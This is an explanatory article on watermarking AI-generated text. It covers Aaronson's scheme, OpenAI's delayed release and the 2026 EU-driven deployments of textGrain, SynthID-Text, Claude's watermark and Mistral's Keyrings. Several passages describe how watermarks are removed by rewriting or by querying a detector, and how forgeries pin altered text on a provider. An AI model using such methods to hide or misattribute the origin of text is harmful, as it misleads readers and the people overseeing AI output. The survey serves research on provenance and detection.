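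No code of this kind protects against a complete rewrite, which makes more edits than any such code can tolerate. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also note in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that an attacker can always remove an undetectable watermark by making a number of requests proportional to the length of the text.

### Publishing the key

As long as the key is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the detector. Filan imagined police asking OpenAI whether GPT wrote a letter that helped a terrorist. OpenAI would get into trouble if it said yes, and nobody else could check its answer if it said no.

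If OpenAI published the key, anyone could run the detector, but anyone could also keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. A rival could build an offensive chatbot and use the key to make its output look like OpenAI's. Aaronson therefore thought the key should stay secret if the watermark was to help against forgery. For people who want to prove that GPT said something, he suggested a permanent link to an official copy of the conversation. A missing link doesn't expose a forgery, though, because plenty of genuine GPT text would have no link either.

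Even if the key is secret, attackers can use a public detection service to check whether each attempt worked. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) addresses this problem with codes that remain robust when an attacker can repeatedly query the decoder. Christ, Golowich and their coauthors went further with a watermark that resists a bounded number of edits even from someone who has the detection key. Its owner could publish that key without making removal easier, but forgery would remain a concern.

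Some forgeries don't require the key. Inserting "not" into a marked 200-token answer can reverse its meaning while breaking only four of the original N-grams, so in the coin-toss example the score stays almost seven standard deviations above chance. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes this as a general conflict. Watermarks that survive editing let people attribute altered text to the provider, while digital signatures that nobody can forge are easy to remove. Combining the two doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can remove the signature and edit the watermarked text.

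Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, partly resolve the conflict by defining forgery more narrowly. Their detector should accept a text that is close to something the model wrote, and producing any other text that passes should be infeasible. A text with a single changed word would still pass, but the detector can also recover the original passage, so a reader could see what someone had changed. They prove these guarantees only for substitutions, not for insertions and deletions.

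Their construction also has a public-key version, in which anyone can check for the mark but only the owner of a private key can insert it. Aaronson wanted such a scheme in 2023 but did not know how to build one. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier scheme, by Fairoze and colleagues in 2023, that hides a publicly verifiable signature in the text by generating candidate passages and rejecting those that don't fit. Lin and colleagues' advance was to combine resistance to forgery with resistance to editing. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) instead uses the public key for writing codewords, and reading them requires a secret key.

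Aaronson's other open problem was a watermark for models whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them with ordinary sampling, which adds no watermark. He wanted a mark inside the weights that nobody could remove without more or less retraining the model from scratch. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), cited in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), takes up this problem. Puccetti still considers open-weight models an additional challenge because individuals can fine-tune them into new models. A mark in the weights would therefore have to survive further training as well as edits to the text.

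## Why OpenAI held it back, and what was deployed in 2026

### The report of August 2024

On 4 August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for catching students who cheat with ChatGPT, a text watermark with a matching detector, but had not released it. According to the newspaper, the tool was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, and the company had been debating it for about two years. According to The Verge's summary of the story, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the system had been ready for about a year, and OpenAI was torn between doing what seemed responsible and protecting its revenue.

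The 99.9 percent could be the share of marked texts that the detector catches, or the confidence a reader can have in a positive result. Aaronson used the same number in the second sense in his October 2025 talk. Either way, the figure means little unless we know how much text counts as "enough".

OpenAI confirmed on the day of the story that it had developed a text watermark, but did not describe the design or mention Aaronson. The tool was very probably his scheme or a descendant of it. Kirchner had a working prototype in 2022, and the special-character trick that OpenAI listed as a weakness is the pineapple trick from Aaronson's slides. Aaronson has also said that OpenAI "never deployed my method" and blamed the same fear of losing customers that the newspaper described. But OpenAI's engineers may have changed the scheme by 2024, so the 99.9 percent figure may not apply to the version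 he presented in public.

The story also revealed two surveys from April 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and 69 percent thought cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

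These results are compatible, since people can want to know when others use AI without wanting anyone to know when they use it themselves. The mention of a rival also means OpenAI was measuring how users would react if it were the only company with a watermark. They might have reacted less strongly to a watermark in every chatbot.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI said in its August 2024 statement that it had put audio and images first because people widely considered them riskier than text. It also said the watermark was too easy for bad actors to get around.

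OpenAI's third concern was that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI as a writing aid, particularly non-native English speakers. If someone writes an essay in imperfect English and ChatGPT changes enough words while polishing it, the result carries a watermark, and the detector can't tell it from an essay that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in Claude's watermark. A teacher who treats the watermark as proof of cheating would therefore punish people for getting help with the language. But the harm comes from the teacher's conclusion, so OpenAI could have reduced it by explaining what a positive result means.

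OpenAI also worried about false positives at scale. At a rate of one in a thousand, a detector that checks a million human-written essays will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. The company was therefore interested in signed metadata, which produces no false positives. But metadata is attached to a file, so a student can remove it by pasting the text into a new document. With Aaronson's scheme, the operator could instead require stronger evidence before flagging an essay. Requiring about twice as much text would cut the expected number of false accusations from 1,000 to one, so the objection is much weaker for long essays than for short passages.

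OpenAI did not include losing customers among its public reasons for holding the watermark back. Aaronson recalled that the company was worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the idea of watermarking and leave for a competitor. He wanted OpenAI to deploy the scheme, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account is credible because the second survey shows that OpenAI had at least measured this risk. His account is also consistent with the other reasons having mattered.

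Willison made the best case for waiting. Several companies now offered capable models, so a student determined to cheat could switch to one without a watermark. If only one company introduced a watermark, it would lose customers without stopping much cheating. The users with the most to hide would leave first, so the detector would mostly catch people who hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong.

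On the other hand, about 70 percent of the surveyed users did not say they would use ChatGPT less, and a watermark that careful cheats can evade would still catch some careless ones. If every company waits for its rivals, nobody will introduce a watermark. Google DeepMind added one to Gemini before the law required it, but gave few outsiders access to the detector. A watermark that few people can check is unlikely to drive users away, but it also does little to help teachers.

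### The European deadline

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way so that it is detectable as AI-generated. The documentation engineer Brittney Ball explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) that systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

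The law weakened the competitive argument for waiting, since OpenAI's rivals in Europe now had the same duty. OpenAI had already added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company extended the watermark to text in the EU on 5 October "to comply with the EU AI Act". This order is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it had put images and audio first.

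When OpenAI announced textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it still called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reported that the company chose not to make the watermark a global default, saying that starting in one region gave it "room to learn". This also means that OpenAI uses the watermark by default only where its competitors must use one too.

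In the EU, OpenAI automatically watermarks text for eligible users on all ChatGPT plans and in Codex, its coding agent. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for certain models in the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own products. Researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI approves them case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't reveal the user or the conversation. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of the risk of errors, although anyone can use the company's tools for checking images and audio.

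OpenAI said in October that the EU rollout would take a few weeks. On 6 November, an explainer by Timewell (2026) still described it as "EU-first, rolling out". The grace period has since ended, but it is unclear whether the watermark has reached every eligible user.

### How textGrain differs from Aaronson's scheme

textGrain avoids the repeated answers of Aaronson's scheme by leaving part of each choice to fresh random numbers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how it works.

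At each step, the server uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into $B$ blocks. It also generates a table of pseudorandom Gumbel numbers, with a row for each block and $m$ columns, and selects one column. It then calculates a second table, in which $\pi(b,j)$ is the joint probability of block $b$ and column $j$. Each row must sum to the model's probability for that block, $P_b$, and each column to $1/m$. Within these limits, the server puts as much probability as it can where the Gumbel numbers are high.

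Finally, the server draws a block using fresh randomness. If it selected column $j$, block $b$ has a probability of $m\,\pi(b,j)$. Within the block, it draws a token according to the model's own relative probabilities. Averaging over the columns gives back the original distribution:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} m\,\pi(b,j) = P_b$$

An entropy budget, $\beta$, limits how far the key can influence the choice:

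$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, P_b \cdot \tfrac{1}{m}\big) \le \beta H$$

The left side is the average entropy the choice loses once someone knows the column, and $H$ is the entropy of the next token. With a budget of 0, the text carries no watermark, and with a budget of 0.28, at least 72 percent of the entropy remains on average.

Suppose two tokens, "big" and "large", are equally likely and in different blocks, and the probability table has two columns. The Gumbel numbers favor "big" in the first column and "large" in the second. With a budget of about 0.28, the first column contains 0.4 for "big" and 0.1 for "large", and the second column has these values swapped. If the server selects the first column, it writes "big" 80 percent of the time and "large" 20 percent of the time. Under Aaronson's rule, the server would write the same word every time.

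The detector is closer to Aaronson's. It converts the Gumbel number for each chosen block and column into a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and adds up $\ln(1/(1-Y))$. This is Aaronson's score with $Y$ in place of $r$, and the score of unmarked text again follows a gamma distribution. textGrain also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, as his scheme does. Like the green list, it sorts the vocabulary into blocks and keeps some real randomness.

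Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's watermark when the model is nearly certain of each token. With the best possible test, the text needed for detection grows roughly as $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta)$ for Aaronson's scheme and as $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ for textGrain with a fixed number of columns. Here $\Delta$ is the probability that the model picks something other than its most likely token, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of tokens that still carry the watermark after editing. If $\Delta$ falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, detection takes about 10 times as much text for Aaronson's scheme and about 100 times as much for textGrain.

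textGrain's signal is weak because it has a limited number of columns, not because of the randomness it retains. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy scheme that retains just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Under Aaronson's rule, an unlikely token is strong evidence of the watermark because it is chosen only when its number is extreme. In textGrain, an unlikely block competes for a place among only $m$ columns, and the number that selects it is usually less extreme. More columns would strengthen the signal but require more computation for every token.

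The difference is smaller in practice than those growth rates suggest. Aaronson's simple sum is not the best test for his watermark. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, the same sum detects the watermark wherever detection is possible. If both detectors use the sum, textGrain's signal per token is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

### How well textGrain works

OpenAI tested the detector with a target false positive rate of 1 percent. On psychology texts, it caught about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and about 95 percent of passages of 400 tokens. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, which leaves less choice of wording.

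If ChatGPT wrote 20 of a class's 100 short essays with the watermark, the detector would flag 16 of them and about one of the other 80, based on the 200-token rates. OpenAI's 2023 classifier would have flagged about five of the 20 and seven of the 80. But this comparison assumes that the students didn't edit the text. In OpenAI's editing test, detection fell from 92 percent to 66 percent when 10 percent of the words were changed, and to 17 percent when 25 percent were.

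OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, compares several watermarks on a model with 9 billion parameters, after adjusting them to allow the same variety of answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detectors for textGrain and SynthID-Text each caught 89 percent of watermarked 200-token answers. That is higher than the 80 percent OpenAI reported, despite the stricter threshold, which shows how much the results depend on the model, the prompts and the strength of the watermark.

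The gap widened when Meta's researchers used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up large models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. It is hard to watermark the replacement properly without changing its probabilities. Detection fell to 67 percent for textGrain and 50 percent for SynthID-Text. OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding raised textGrain to 84 percent but produced about 5 percent fewer tokens per round. Meta's new watermark, TextSeal2, reached 89 percent without that slowdown. Its designers ran the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

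### Gemini and Claude

SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini, also combines the key with real randomness. The server randomly samples several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, deciding each match by scores computed from the key and the preceding tokens.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and there is a single match. Half the time, both candidates are the same token, so the key has no effect. Otherwise, the key determines the winner, so the favored token wins 75 percent of the time overall. Each token is equally likely to be the favored one, so both still have a 50 percent probability when averaged over keys. More rounds, each with new scores, strengthen the signal and make the choice less random.

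Aaronson called Google's method "extremely similar" to his own, and his August 2026 post described it as based on his scheme. The principle is the same, but Google's method uses a different selection rule, a tournament. People outside Google have to apply to use the detector, and in 2025 Aaronson complained that the company had been "stingy" with access. The detector was little help to colleagues who were begging him for a way to catch cheating students.

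Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Gemini with and without the watermark and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic later announced its version for Claude, on 14 August 2026, and also reported no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting the watermark, including when customers use them through other companies' cloud services. On several older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or other sampling settings.

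Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and European civil society groups can request access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. An individual who wants to check a suspicious email would not qualify.

### Mistral returns to Aaronson's rule

On 2 December 2026, the day the grace period ended, the French company Mistral published a watermark called Keyrings. It is the closest to Aaronson's of the four companies' watermarks. It uses Gumbel-max sampling with secret PRF keys and the preceding tokens, which is the other mathematical form of his selection rule.

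Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains how the company dealt with repeated answers. The server has several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one at random for each request, so someone who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers. But the detector has no record of which keyring the server used. If it simply tried 16 keyrings in turn, it would have 16 chances to raise a false alarm, so each test's false-alarm rate would have to be about 16 times lower to keep the overall rate the same. By Aaronson's formula, going from one false alarm in 1,000 to one in 16,000 requires only about 40 percent more text. Marking half of the N-grams, the remedy Filan suggested, requires four times as much text.

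Mistral can add more variety by blending each keyed number with fresh noise, a method it took from another watermark called AutoMark. The server converts the PRF's number $r$ to a point on a bell curve, mixes in a random draw $\eta$ from the same curve, and converts the result back:

$$\tilde r = \Phi\!\left(\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(r) + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives Aaronson's scheme, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary sampling. When $\rho$ is 0.95, a value Mistral tested, an $r$ of 0.9 ends up between 0.82 and 0.94 about two-thirds of the time, so the favored token is still usually, but not always, chosen. This refines the blending Aaronson suggested in 2023.

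Mistral's detector, TextOrca, caught 91 to 95 percent of watermarked 256-token answers with a false positive target of 0.1 percent. It beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 when the loss of variety was similar. Mistral ran these tests itself, but it also had the proofs of the method's guarantees checked by computer in the proof language Lean. In its summary of the work, Mistral does not give terms of access to TextOrca or name any products that use the watermark.

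### Who can check

Most readers still can't check a text for these watermarks. On the day the grace period ended, Aaronson told the news site EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a company can meet its legal duty with a mark that readers can't see.

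TextSeal2 offers a possible compromise. It combines two keys into one set of random numbers, then applies Aaronson's rule. The company could publish one key so that anyone could run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for full-strength checks and exposing attempts to manipulate the public signal.
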